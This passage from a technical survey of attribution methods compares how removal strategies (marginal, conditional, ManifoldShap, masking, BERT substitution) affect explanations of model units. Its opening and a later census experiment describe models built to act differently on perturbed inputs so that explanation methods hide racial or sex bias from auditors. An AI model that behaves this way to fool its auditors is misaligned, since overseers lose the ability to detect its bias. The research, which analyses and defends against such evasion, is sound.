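Real people get the biased decision, but a perturbation-based explanation method mostly queries ψ, so it credits the irrelevant inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) notes that race can get no credit at all. This is a stronger objection to marginal values than the census experiment, because here the explanation is wrong about what the model computes on real records. Attempts to defend against the attack continued for years, including *SHLIME* (2025).

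The attack proves that such models are possible but not that they are common. Ordinary training does not reward a network for recognising perturbed inputs and treating them differently, so a network trained this way is unlikely to contain such a clean switch. A rougher version could arise by accident, as with neuron C, described earlier, which fires on mask symbols.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalized the problem as a theorem in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models enough to reduce their capacity to fit random labels. In one of their examples, two inputs are always equal, so all data lie on the diagonal of a square. Changing a model's values away from the diagonal can then give it the Shapley values of any other model in the class that makes the same prediction at the explained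 point, without changing any output on real data. A marginal explanation therefore gives no information about how the model behaves on the data.

Realistic inputs alone would not solve everything. Günther and colleagues also prove that marginal values are informative for shallow decision trees but uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, even when the inputs are not perfectly correlated. A very deep tree can change its output within tiny regions, so its average values at one point are weak evidence about any other point. These theorems concern a single explanation at a single point, but a researcher who describes a unit usually tests many texts.

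### The costs of conditional replacement

Conditional values avoid inputs that never occur, but they give credit to features the model doesn't use, as the earlier linear example showed. Taufiq and colleagues showed this on the kind of model Slack and colleagues had built. They used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida and a second data set on crime in US communities, and added two irrelevant columns that correlated with race. The model used only race on real records, yet conditional values ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race in both data sets. An auditor would again have missed the bias, but because of the correlation rather than the model's response to unrealistic inputs.

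The second cost is that someone has to estimate the conditional distribution. Frye and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. One trains a generative model to fill in missing inputs. The other trains a second network *g*, often called a surrogate, to predict the first model's output from the kept inputs alone, by minimising

E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*ₛ))²]

over random examples and random sets of kept inputs. The best possible *g* is exactly the conditional value function. On the drug data, where the best possible error was 0.0436, the surrogate reached 0.0441 and the generative model 0.0536, while marginal replacement had an error of 0.0634. Because conditional replacement minimises this error by definition, the numbers show how good the estimates are and not which value function is better.

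Yeh, Lee and colleagues found problems with both approaches in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. They trained the generative model on small photographs and found that it often changed the parts it was supposed to keep, such as the colour of a truck's cab or a dog's ear. For the surrogate, they proved that the *g* with the lowest possible error on a finite training set averages the model's output over training examples with exactly the same kept values. This brings back the equal credits that Sundararajan and Najmi found for values that never recur. A surrogate that fits its training data less closely can avoid this.

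They illustrated the problem with the function 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ and a third input that doesn't affect its output. At a point where the third input had an unusually high value, an estimate with a surrogate gave it more credit than the two inputs the function uses, even with 100,000 training examples. Sampling from an estimated distribution brought its credit close to zero, but only with more than 10,000 examples.

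By 2026, software for conditional values was easier to find, but its estimates still varied. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran each calculation five times, with different random seeds, for 79 patients from a diabetes data set. Two runs agreed on the three most important inputs in 83.9 per cent of cases for conditional values and 77.0 per cent for marginal ones. The conditional runs used 1,000 random samples and the marginal runs used 100 background examples, which may explain part of the difference. Results that agree across runs can also share the same error. Gnasso points out that *shapr* (2025), a widely applicable package for conditional values, provides no confidence intervals with guaranteed coverage for its importance estimates.

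### Weighting activations by how likely the input is

In the compromise that Yeh and colleagues propose, the removed parts take their values from a fixed reference input *x*′, and the probability density *p* of the mixed input weights the activation:

*v*(*S*) = *a*(*x*ₛ, *x*′ᵣ) · *p*(*x*ₛ, *x*′ᵣ)

They call this the joint baseline value function. To make sure that activations on improbable inputs count for little, they require that if two models satisfy

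|*a*₁(*x*) − *a*₂(*x*)| · *p*(*x*) ≤ ε for every input *x*,

their value functions differ by at most a fixed multiple of ε. The joint baseline meets this condition at once, because *v* is itself the product of an activation and a density. The ordinary baseline method fails it because it ignores *p*.

Conditional values fail it too, because they divide by the probability of the kept inputs, which can be very small. If a word occurs in one text in a million, an activation that hardly matters to the data as a whole can still determine the conditional average for that word. Rare inputs can therefore distort conditional values, even though inputs that never occur cannot.

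Yeh and colleagues prove that their value function is the only one that satisfies a list of properties involving both the model and the density. It is linear in each. Two inputs get equal credit if they have the same effect on the model and the same effect on the density, and an input gets zero credit if it affects neither. In return, the method loses the familiar guarantees that an input the model ignores gets no credit and that the credits add up to a difference in activation. Such an input can receive credit if it makes the whole input more or less likely, and the credits add up to *a*(*x*)*p*(*x*) − *a*(*x*′)*p*(*x*′).

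The density has to be estimated, so Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish real inputs from artificially mixed ones, using equal numbers of each. If *c*(*x*) is the probability it assigns to *x* being real, and all the mixtures are equally likely, then *p*(*x*) is proportional to *c*(*x*)/(1 − *c*(*x*)). This is easier than learning to fill in every possible gap. On part of the ImageNet photo collection, training the classifier took 74 seconds, while training a surrogate took 2,976 seconds.

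The researchers tested the method on census data with a model that favoured one sex. Further training reversed the effect of sex on the model's predictions for unrealistic inputs but left more than 99 per cent of its predictions on the test data unchanged. The marginal value for sex became negative, conditional values fell by more than half, and the joint baseline value fell only slightly. However, when they tested the conditional method that uses a surrogate, they manipulated the surrogate itself, which an outside attacker could do only with access to the auditor's tools.

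One test on photographs removed the pixels with the most credit first and measured how fast the output fell, where a lower score is better. Each of the two baseline methods scored best on the quantity it is designed to explain. The ordinary baseline had the lowest score for the model's output (0.504, against 0.549 for the joint baseline and 0.556 for conditional values), and the joint baseline had the lowest score for output times density (0.207, against 0.270 and 0.348).

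Taufiq and colleagues object that output times density is the wrong thing to explain. Let two independent inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and let *f*(*x*) = exp(*x*₁²/2), which depends only on *x*₁. The density is exp(−*x*₁²/2 − *x*₂²/2)/2π, so the product is

*f*(*x*)*p*(*x*) = exp(−*x*₂²/2)/2π

The first input has cancelled out, so all the attribution goes to another input, even though the function depends only on the first.

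### Keeping only the realistic replacements

Taufiq and colleagues keep the model's output as it is and restrict where to evaluate it. Let *Z* be the set of inputs that count as realistic. Their value function, ManifoldShap, is an interventional average over *Z* only. If the inputs to the program do not cause one another, it is

*v*(*S*) = E[*a*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ) | (*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ) is in *Z*]

In practice, one draws replacements as in the marginal method, discards any unrealistic inputs this produces, and averages the activation over the rest. To identify the unrealistic inputs, one can use a classifier that estimates whether an input belongs to *Z*, the set of realistic inputs. *Z* can be all inputs with a density above some threshold, or the smallest region that holds a given share of the data, such as 99.9 per cent.

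What a model does outside *Z* has no effect on ManifoldShap's credits. Of all the distributions that give this protection, ManifoldShap averages over the one closest to the interventional distribution. Its credits are linear in the model and add up to *a*(*x*) minus the average activation within *Z*. But an unused input is certain to get zero credit only if *Z* is a box, so that whether one input is realistic never depends on the others. Correlated inputs violate this condition. Two inputs that play the same role in the model get equal credit only if the density and *Z* are also symmetric in those inputs.

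A small change to the earlier example shows how much depends on the threshold. Suppose 49 per cent of texts contain both "Burkina" and "Faso", 49 per cent contain neither, and 1 per cent contain each word without the other. One unit responds only to "Burkina". The other, unit E, has an activation of 2 on "Faso" without "Burkina". Each pair in the table gives the credit for "Burkina" first, and the reference for the joint baseline is a text with neither word.

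| Value function | "Burkina" alone | E |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0.50, 0.00) | (−0.01, 0.49) |
| Conditional | (0.26, 0.24) | (0.23, 0.25) |
| Joint baseline | (0.25, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.25) |
| ManifoldShap, threshold 5 per cent | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| ManifoldShap, threshold 0.5 per cent | (0.50, 0.00) | (−0.01, 0.49) |

With the low threshold, all four combinations count as realistic, and ManifoldShap equals the marginal version. With the high threshold, only texts with both words or neither remain, and the result nearly matches conditional replacement. The method is a compromise between the two only when enough of the mixed inputs are realistic. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that it describes the model's use of its inputs less accurately when realistic inputs are sparse.

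The researchers compared the methods on a function that returns the first of two inputs, which had a correlation of 0.85. Conditional values gave more credit to the unused second input for over 30 per cent of 500 data points, close to the 32 per cent that the earlier formula for correlated normal inputs implies. The joint baseline, averaged over many reference inputs, did so for about 20 per cent, ManifoldShap for 4 per cent and marginal values for none. When they changed the function on the rarest 0.1 per cent of inputs, the share of points where the second input got more credit rose to more than 50 per cent for marginal values but only about 10 per cent for ManifoldShap.

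On the defendant and crime data, ManifoldShap ranked race first for most people and never ranked an irrelevant column first. This was a favourable test, because the attack and the defence used the same set *Z*. A real auditor would have to guess which set the attacker had used, and any manipulation inside the auditor's *Z* would still affect the result. The experiments also measured accuracy against the marginal value of the original function, which conditional values do not try to match.

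Neither compromise is easy to apply to a unit in a language model. A text that keeps five of its 20 words and takes the rest from elsewhere is almost never realistic, so ManifoldShap would discard nearly every draw. The joint baseline could use a language model's estimate of a text's probability, but a single odd word can lower that estimate by a factor of a thousand, so differences in probability would easily outweigh differences in activation.

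Replacing one word at a time is more manageable. For "everyone" in "everyone except Tom", a researcher could try many words and keep only those that leave a plausible sentence. ManifoldShap would weight the remaining words by how common they are overall, while conditional replacement would weight them by how likely they are before "except Tom". Both would include "nobody", but a common word that is barely plausible there would get more weight under ManifoldShap than under conditional replacement.

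## Masking, deleting and randomly replacing words

Masking a word, deleting it or replacing it with a random one takes little compute and needs no second model, but each operation changes the input in ways other than removing the word.

### What reaches the network

The researcher reads the "except" neuron's activation at the word "except" in "Last night everyone except Tom came" and wants to know how much "everyone" contributes to it.

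| Operation on "everyone" | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| Mask or padding token | The learned vector of a special symbol in third position |
| Zero vector | A list of zeros in third position |
| Blocked attention | The full sentence, but no other token can take information from the third position |
| Deletion | "Last night except Tom came", with "except" in third position instead of fourth |
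| Random word from the vocabulary | For instance "Last night granite except Tom came" |
| Random word from a text collection | For instance "Last night the except Tom came" |

A special symbol has its own vector, so a unit can respond to it as it would to a word. Some symbols also have other uses. Padding tokens extend short texts so that all texts in a batch are the same length, and end-of-text tokens separate documents. If an end-of-text token replaces "everyone", a unit that detects the beginning of a document may fire at the next word, "except".

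A zero vector looks like pure absence, but the network doesn't skip the position. An attention block gives each available token a score *s* and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*s*ₖ)

An attention score of zero still contributes exp(0) = 1 to the softmax sum, so the empty position can take weight away from the real words. Some networks also add a position vector to each word's vector, so the result isn't zero even when the word's vector is.

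Blocking attention to a position removes it from the sum, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. Suppose the weights at "except" are 0.1 for "Last", 0.2 for "night", 0.5 for "everyone" and 0.2 for "except" itself. Blocking "everyone" changes the other three to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A unit that responds to "night" may therefore become more active, although "night" has not changed.

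After a deletion, a unit may react to the shifted positions or to the newly adjacent words "night except". A random replacement word has its own meaning, so a unit that detects minerals will fire on "granite". Averaging over many random words evens out the effects of their meanings, but not the effect of using words that don't fit the sentence. The source of the words also matters, because sampling uniformly from the vocabulary gives many rare entries, including word fragments and bits of computer code, while sampling from running text often gives "the" or a comma.

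One check is to apply the same operation to a word that should be irrelevant. If masking "Last" lowers the activation as much as masking "everyone" does, the drop is weak evidence that "everyone" matters.

### Predictions that survive on nonsense

Feng, Wallace and colleagues gave an early warning about deletion in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018). They repeatedly deleted the least important word of an input until any further deletion would have changed the model's prediction. They did this for questions about a paragraph, questions about a picture, and pairs of sentences where the model judged whether one follows from the other. On average, only 1.5 to 2.3 words were left. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", but the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored 32 out of 100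 on the shortened questions about paragraphs, against 81 on the full questions.

The importance of the remaining words also changed erratically. In a question about which company had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from most to least important after one more deletion. A word's measured effect can therefore depend on which supposedly unimportant words remain.

Some of these strange inputs were still informative. In one example, a paragraph said where two football teams had trained, and the question was where the Broncos had practised. After "Broncos" was deleted from the question, the model still gave the same answer with high confidence. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the model, not in the explanation method, because the test correctly showed that the model could answer without the team's name. A faithful account of the model should include the fact that it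 didn't need the name.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, gave a more general argument against such inputs. But for a single trained model, they reject the usual complaint that a drop in performance may come from the input being unusual, because replacing the words is plainly what changed the output. Training on such inputs would produce a different model.

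Their own objection concerns what people expect. People take an explanation to show what a model has learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, the output depends more on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and on the model's prior, the tendencies its design gives it before training. Hase and colleagues imagine a model fine-tuned to judge whether single words are positive or negative. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone mask, so the importance of any word is

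*f*(word) − *f*(mask)

The training data contain no lone mask, so they never taught the model what the second term should be.

The same could happen with a unit. Suppose two networks differ only in their random seed, and each has an "except" neuron with an activation of 4.0 on the original sentence. Masking "everyone" lowers one activation to 0.5 and the other to 3.0. The word's score is then 3.5 in one network and 1.0 in the other, even if the neurons behave alike on all real text.

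This matters less for an account meant to be true to the model, since a response that depends on the seed is still a property of that network. It is also unclear how much the seed matters. Feng and colleagues fed 150 of their shortened sentences to a second model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3 per cent of the time. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33 per cent. Both models had learned from the same data, in which single words can hint at the answer, so their responses to nonsense were partly learned. The agreement may not hold for masking, because deletion leaves real words in the input.

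### Five removal methods compared

Hase and colleagues also measured which operations disturb a model least. They took BERT and RoBERTa, which had already learned to fill in masked words, and trained them to judge film reviews and to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They used ten random seeds for each pairing of model and task. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and recorded how far accuracy fell. Every method removed the same tokens, so they attributed any difference between methods to how unfamiliar the inputs were.

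Mask tokens and blocked attention did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 points for RoBERTa on the sentence pairs, and by up to 2.4 and 4.7 points on the reviews. On the reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa. Averaging over words suggested by a language model regularly trailed the best method by more than 10 points.

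The most natural replacements surprisingly came out among the worst, possibly because the methods were compared on accuracy. A mask leaves the remaining evidence unchanged, but a plausible word adds new evidence that may be wrong. If a model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull", a positive review may become negative. A classifier that correctly reads the new text as negative is then marked wrong, because the original label was positive. The comparison is more convincing for the other four methods, which add no sensible words.

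Even there, the ranking holds for BERT and RoBERTa, which were pretrained on masked text, so the good result for masks is no surprise. Accuracy also depends on the whole network, and a single unit can change a lot while the final answer stays the same.

### Whether a mask is neutral

A more favourable view of masks is still common. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how small changes to a prompt's format affect a model. They mask "green" in "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner, and write that this removes the word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts".

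Much depends on this assumption, because their method runs the model on every combination of masked and unmasked words. With two words, the joint contribution of "green" and "hand" is

*v*(both) − *v*("green" only) − *v*("hand" only) + *v*(neither)

and three of the four terms come from masked text. They prove that such contributions add up exactly to the model's output on every masked version of the sentence. But this follows from algebra and would be equally true if the mask were the word "granite", so it doesn't show that the mask is neutral.

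Qin and colleagues tested 50 models, all trained to predict the next word and none to fill in masks. As a mask, they used each model's token for unknown words if it had a suitable one, and otherwise a padding token. The mask was therefore sometimes the end-of-text token, the token that ends a speaker's turn, a reserved token, or one that pads images. In their comparison of six Qwen3 models of different sizes, four got the end-of-text token and two got the image-padding token, so part of any difference between sizes could come from the choice of token.

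There is direct evidence that masks are unfamiliar to next-word predictors. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, one tuned to follow instructions in general and the other fine-tuned for the task. They calculated how improbable 200 sentences from film reviews were under each model and set a threshold that only 1 per cent of the originals exceeded. Then they changed 10 to 50 per cent of the tokens and counted how many of the altered texts exceeded the threshold. The ranges below cover three methods of choosing the tokens.

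| Operation | Instruction-tuned model | Model fine-tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% | 1–2% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–1% |
| Blocked attention | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0.3–2% |

The numbers for the special tokens are high partly because of how the measure works. A next-word predictor gives almost no probability to a symbol it never had to predict, and one such symbol may be enough to push a text over the threshold. The test therefore shows that the model gives the text a low probability, which contradicts the claim of no artefacts, but it doesn't show that any unit inside the model responds erratically.

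The low numbers in the last column are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them as a sign that fine-tuned models cope better with damaged text. But they also explain that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language a model needs to detect such damage, so the measure may have stopped working, in which case the texts are as strange as before.

Masks can also push a model's answers in one direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, call this missingness bias. They measure how far the frequencies of a model's answers shift when parts of the input are missing. Among other models, they tested Llama-3.1-8B, a next-word predictor, on medical exam questions where the made-up word UNKWORDS replaced the missing words. They report that the bias depends strongly on the share of the input that is missing. Replacing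 one word in a long text should therefore bias the answers less than calculating Shapley values, which sometimes requires removing most of the words.

Their remedy corrects the network's outputs without changing the network. If *z* is the list of output scores on a masked input, they compute *Wz* + *b* and choose *W* and *b* so that the corrected prediction matches the one on the intact input as often as possible. This reduces the bias, but it doesn't change a unit's activation, which is computed before the output. The same idea could be applied to the activation by replacing *a* with *wa* + *b*. But as long as *w* is positive, the words would stay in the same order of importance, and any word whose rank was due to the mask would keep that rank.

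The claim that masks are harmless is more plausible for BERT and RoBERTa, but such networks were usually trained with only 12 or 15 per cent of the tokens masked, so a text with half its words masked is still unusual for them. They were also trained to predict the missing word. If "Burkina" is masked before "Faso", the network may infer it from "Faso", and a unit in a later layer may respond as though "Burkina" were there. The mask then works more like conditional replacement because the meaning remains, and it would be just as hard to tell which of the two words the unit uses.

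### Fine-tuning on masked text

If masks are a problem because the network hasn't learned to handle them, one solution is to train it on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every example to the training data, with the same correct answer but only 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on intact inputs fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The differences between the removal methods almost disappeared, although blocked attention still beat zero vectors by 2.2 points with 80 per cent of the tokens removed.

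Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this to any amount of masking. They left half of each training batch intact and, in each text in the other half, masked a randomly chosen share of the tokens, between 0 and 100 per cent. Across 16 datasets, RoBERTa trained this way was as accurate on intact text as RoBERTa trained in the ordinary way, though it needed up to about twice as many passes through the data.

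Madsen and colleagues also show why ordinary fine-tuning isn't enough, even for a network pretrained to fill in masks. When a text is fully masked, a model should give the most common answer. RoBERTa did worse than that after ordinary fine-tuning, and they think such models tend to forget the mask token. After masked fine-tuning, it reached the expected level.

Their second check is more relevant to units because it uses the network's internal activations. They recorded activations on validation texts and tested whether the activations on new masked texts could have come from the same distribution. Only masked fine-tuning passed consistently. But they had masked the validation texts in the same way as the training texts, so passing means that a masked text resembles other masked texts. The method makes masked texts in-distribution by adding them to the training distribution, even though nobody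 writes such texts.

This training also changes what masking measures. A classifier trained to give the right answer from any random subset of words learns to use the remaining words as evidence about the missing ones. With "Burkina" masked and "Faso" left, it should give the same answer as before, whether or not the original network used "Burkina".

A more basic limit is that fine-tuning changes the weights, so the neuron under study is no longer the original one. A sparse autoencoder made for the old activations may not fit the new ones either. Madsen and colleagues raise the same objection against earlier methods that retrain a model for every test. They solve this by deploying the fine-tuned model, so the model they measure is the one in use. This works for someone building a classifier, but not for a researcher who wants to understand a unit in an existing language model.

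Comparing the unit's activations on ordinary text before and after the training would only partly help. Even if they matched perfectly, the unit's responses to masked text could have changed, since the training was meant to change how the network responds to masks. The researcher would use those responses to explain the unit.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is harder to extend to next-word predictors. They suggest masking random tokens during training while the model still learns to predict the next word. For models that follow instructions, they suggest starting the prompt with a note that some of the text may be redacted. This leaves the weights unchanged, but it adds text that a unit can respond to.

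### Adding a little noise

Another way to avoid masks is to damage a word's vector slightly and leave the word in place. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, do this in four steps:

1. Draw a random vector *n* with as many entries as a word vector.
2. For each token *i*, search for the largest factor *k*ᵢ at which adding *k*ᵢ*n* to its vector leaves the model's predicted next word unchanged.
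3. Take the smallest of these factors, *k*, so that the same amount of noise is tolerable for every token.
4. Add *kn* to one token at a time. The token's score is the resulting fall in the probability of the original prediction.

For "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", the prediction is "basketball". If "LeBron" tolerates a noise factor of 0.8 and "the" tolerates 2.0, both get noise at 0.8 or less, depending on the other tokens. The procedure is repeated with ten noise vectors. The search assumes that once noise has changed the prediction, more noise won't change it back, but this need not be true of a neural network.

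They compared Noiser with nine other methods on six next-word predictors. On a test of factual sentences such as the one about LeBron James, Noiser had an average faithfulness score of 1.81, against 0.59 for the next-best method and zero for random scores. However, the test erases parts of word vectors, so it may favour Noiser, which also damages vectors only partly. In another test, a larger model had to guess the answer from the half of the words with the highest scores. It succeeded for 45 per cent of the sentences with Noiser's scores and 51 per cent with those from occlusion, which hides one part of the input at a time.

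Ghasemi Madani and colleagues keep the noise small so that inputs stay in-distribution, but their limit on the noise ensures only that the predicted word stays the same. Adding random noise to the vector for "everyone" produces a vector close to a real word's but not equal to any word's. The choice of limit is also less clear than they suggest. Scaling the noise by its expected length gave better scores for both Gemma models, although the smallest tolerable factor was slightly better on average.

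A unit has no predicted word to preserve, so a researcher would need another limit on the noise, such as the highest level at which the unit still fires. Even then, noise measures how sensitive the unit is to small changes in a word's vector, which can differ from how much its activation depends on the word. The "except" neuron might stay fully active for any vector close to the one for "everyone" but stop firing when the word is removed. Noiser would then give "everyone" a score near zero.

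## Replacing words with a language model's suggestions

Noise leaves a word almost intact. A language model can instead replace it with a different word that fits the sentence, so the network under study never receives a mask or a gap. Two methods from 2020 use BERT to propose the replacements. They explain text classifiers, but with small changes they can also explain a unit's activation.

### Input marginalization

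Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, start from the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun." When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, a classifier's probability for "positive" fell from 0.979 to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. With the word "a" in its place, the probability was 0.977. Their method averages over such substitutes in five steps:

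1. Mask one word and let BERT assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap.
2. Keep the candidates with a probability above 0.00001.
3. Put each candidate into the gap and run the classifier on the result.
4. Average the classifier's outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities.
5. Compare this average with the output on the original text.

Only BERT ever receives the mask. If *x*₋ᵢ is the text without word *i* and *w* is a candidate, the average for a class *y* is

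*p*(*y* | *x*₋ᵢ) = Σ *p*(*w* | *x*₋ᵢ) · *p*(*y* | *x*₋ᵢ, *w*)

The score is the difference between the original output and this average, measured in log-odds. An activation is not a probability, so for a unit the plain difference is simpler:

Δᵢ = *a*(*x*) − Σ *p*(*w* | *x*₋ᵢ) · *a*(*x*₋ᵢ, *w*)

The sum is the conditional value function with every word kept except one. The threshold in step 2 avoids most of the computation. On average, 791 of BERT's 30,522 tokens passed it, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with those computed from the full vocabulary.

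When BERT proposes substitutes for "everyone", it also uses the words after "except", which the neuron cannot use. A researcher can hide those words from BERT, or leave them visible to get more natural sentences.

Kim and colleagues found that words tagged as neutral by annotators had an average score of 0.053 with their method, compared with 0.175 with padding tokens. They also replaced the highest-scoring words one after another and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence, where lower is better. The area was 0.497 for their method, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for the padding token.

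But this second test used BERT to replace the words, just as input marginalization does. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test but deleted the words instead, and the ranking reversed. Attribution scores from deleting single words did best, at 0.424, and those from input marginalization did worst, at 0.473 (lower is better), so each method did better when the test removed words the same way it did.

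### Resampling each word

In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) raise the concern that deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical. Suppose a classifier treats ungrammatical sentences as a sign of a negative review. Deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" would then change the prediction, while deleting words from a negative review would not, whatever the words mean.

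Their method, OLM, draws 100 replacements for each word from BERT and subtracts the classifier's average output from the original one:

*r*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − (1/100) Σ *f*(*x*₋ᵢ, *w*ₖ)

This estimates the same Δᵢ as before if *a* replaces *f*, but by sampling instead of a weighted sum. Harbecke and Alt also report the standard deviation of the outputs, which shows how much the choice of word at that position can affect them.

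They compared the scores with those from deleting each word and from replacing it with an unknown-word token on three tasks. The tasks are to judge how two sentences are related (MNLI), whether a film review is positive (SST-2), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The last column comes from Harbecke (2021), *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*. All numbers are correlations between the word scores within a text, averaged over texts.

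| Task | OLM and deletion | OLM and unknown word | Deletion and unknown word |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SST-2 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| CoLA | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The two cruder methods agree with each other more than either agrees with OLM, so the choice of replacement clearly affects which words seem important. The correlations don't show which scores are better, and Harbecke and Alt say no general test for this exists.

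### Words that the context gives away

Replacing a word with itself changes nothing. If BERT gives the original word a probability of *p*₀, the score is therefore

Δᵢ = (1 − *p*₀) · [*a*(*x*) − average activation over the other candidates]

Suppose a unit's activation on "States" is 4.0 after "United" and 0 after any other word. If BERT gives "United" a probability of 0.99, the score for "United" is only 0.04. A unit that ignores "United" would have a score of 0. With 100 random draws, there is a 37 per cent chance that every draw is "United", which would make the two units look identical.

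Pham and colleagues found that BERT's first choice was the original word for 49 per cent of tokens in film reviews, 59 per cent in sentence pairs and 65 per cent in longer reading passages. When BERT chose the original word, it gave that word an average probability above 0.8. In the reading passages, the average size of a score was 0.02 with BERT's replacements and 0.09 with deletion.

In one of their examples, a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons", BERT restored "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. The score for "hot" was close to zero and stayed there each of the three times they set the classifier's last layer to random values. The score therefore reflects BERT and the sentence, and almost nothing about the classifier.

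Harbecke argues instead that a score near zero is correct when the rest of the text determines a word, because the word then adds almost no information. This is reasonable for an account that is true to the data, but for one that is true to the model, the score is wrong by a factor of 100.

We can tell when this has happened from BERT's probabilities, but not from the score alone. The entropy of the probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, is zero if one word is certain and highest if all words are equally likely. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) plotted entropy against importance for the words of seven prompts in eight language models. Words with scores near zero mostly had low entropy, except in the two oldest models. When a unit's score is low, low entropy means that there were hardly any alternatives to compare, while high entropy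 means that many different words would have produced much the same activation.

### Substitutes that share the property

That second case is still ambiguous, because the substitutes may all have the property the unit detects. Suppose BERT proposes four words for the gap in "Last night ___ except Tom came":

| Candidate | Probability | Activation at "except" |
|---|---|---|
| everyone | 0.6 | 4.0 |
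| nobody | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| everybody | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| all | 0.1 | 3.0 |

The average is 3.78, so the score for "everyone" is 0.22, although the neuron would not respond to arbitrary words in its place. The score is low because the context allows only words for a group from which Tom can be missing, and these are the words the neuron responds to. Scores would also be low for a unit that detects dates, first names or past-tense verbs, since a language model usually replaces a date with another date. The table is more informative than the average because it shows several members of the class and how strongly the neuron responds after each.

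The problem appears on a larger scale in the CoLA task. BERT tends to produce grammatical sentences, so its replacements often correct ungrammatical sentences and keep grammatical ones grammatical. In "John paid me against the book", changing "paid" to "pushed" makes the sentence acceptable. Harbecke found an average score per word of 0.275 in sentences that the classifier correctly and confidently judged unacceptable, and 0.038 in acceptable ones. Similarly, a unit that responds to well-formed sentences would seem not to depend on any of their words.

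Even the sign of a word's score depends on the substitutes. Harbecke's classifier gave "good film, but very glum" a 98 per cent probability of being positive, and OLM gave "glum" a positive score for its contribution. That score was positive only because BERT's substitute was "bad" in 26 of 100 draws, and "bad" made the review negative.

Redundant cues add to these problems. Harbecke points out that replacing one word at a time cannot properly test the pattern "good … but … glum", where two of the words may already determine the sentiment of the third. Any method that removes single words has this weakness, but using BERT's suggestions as replacements makes it worse. If "Burkina" is removed from a text that also contains "Faso" and "Ouagadougou", those words can keep a unit for the country active, and they also lead BERT to suggest "Burkina" again.

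### Forcing a different word

The obvious remedy is to exclude the original word from the candidates, which divides the score by 1 − *p*₀, by the formula above. The score for "United" rises from 0.04 to 4.0, which is correct given what the unit computes. The score for "everyone" rises only from 0.22 to 0.55, because the remaining candidates still share the property.

Pham and colleagues object that the other candidates may have a combined probability of almost zero, so the method would produce the unrealistic text it was meant to avoid. BERT's next choice after "hot", for example, was "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001. But an improbable substitute can still be realistic. "Member States" is ordinary English, though much rarer than "United States", so excluding "United" gives a useful test. No ordinary word can replace "Burkina" before "Faso", however, so excluding "Burkina" amounts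 to using a random word instead of an in-distribution substitute.

Another remedy is to replace several words at once. Kim and colleagues do this for two words by filling one gap first and letting BERT see the result before it fills the second:

*p*(*w*₁, *w*₂ | rest) = *p*(*w*₁ | rest) · *p*(*w*₂ | rest, *w*₁)

If a unit fires on "president" in "the United States president", replacing "United" and "States" together prevents the language model from inferring one from the other and allows substitutes such as "the South Korean president". The result shows that the phrase matters but not which of its words does. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With 791 candidates for each of the two words, there are about 626,000, so a researcher has to sample. Harbecke adds that the language model's errors are likely to accumulate with each extra word.

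Pham and colleagues tried this with LIME, which normally deletes about half of the words in each altered text. They filled all the gaps with BERT's first choices. They then deleted the 30 per cent of words with the highest scores from film reviews and trained new classifiers on the rest. Accuracy fell to 70.8 per cent with the BERT version and 77.5 per cent with ordinary LIME, so the BERT version had identified words that were more useful for classification. But it agreed slightly less with human highlights. For single words, BERT's substitutes had no advantage in the same retraining test, and the only significant difference favoured deletion.

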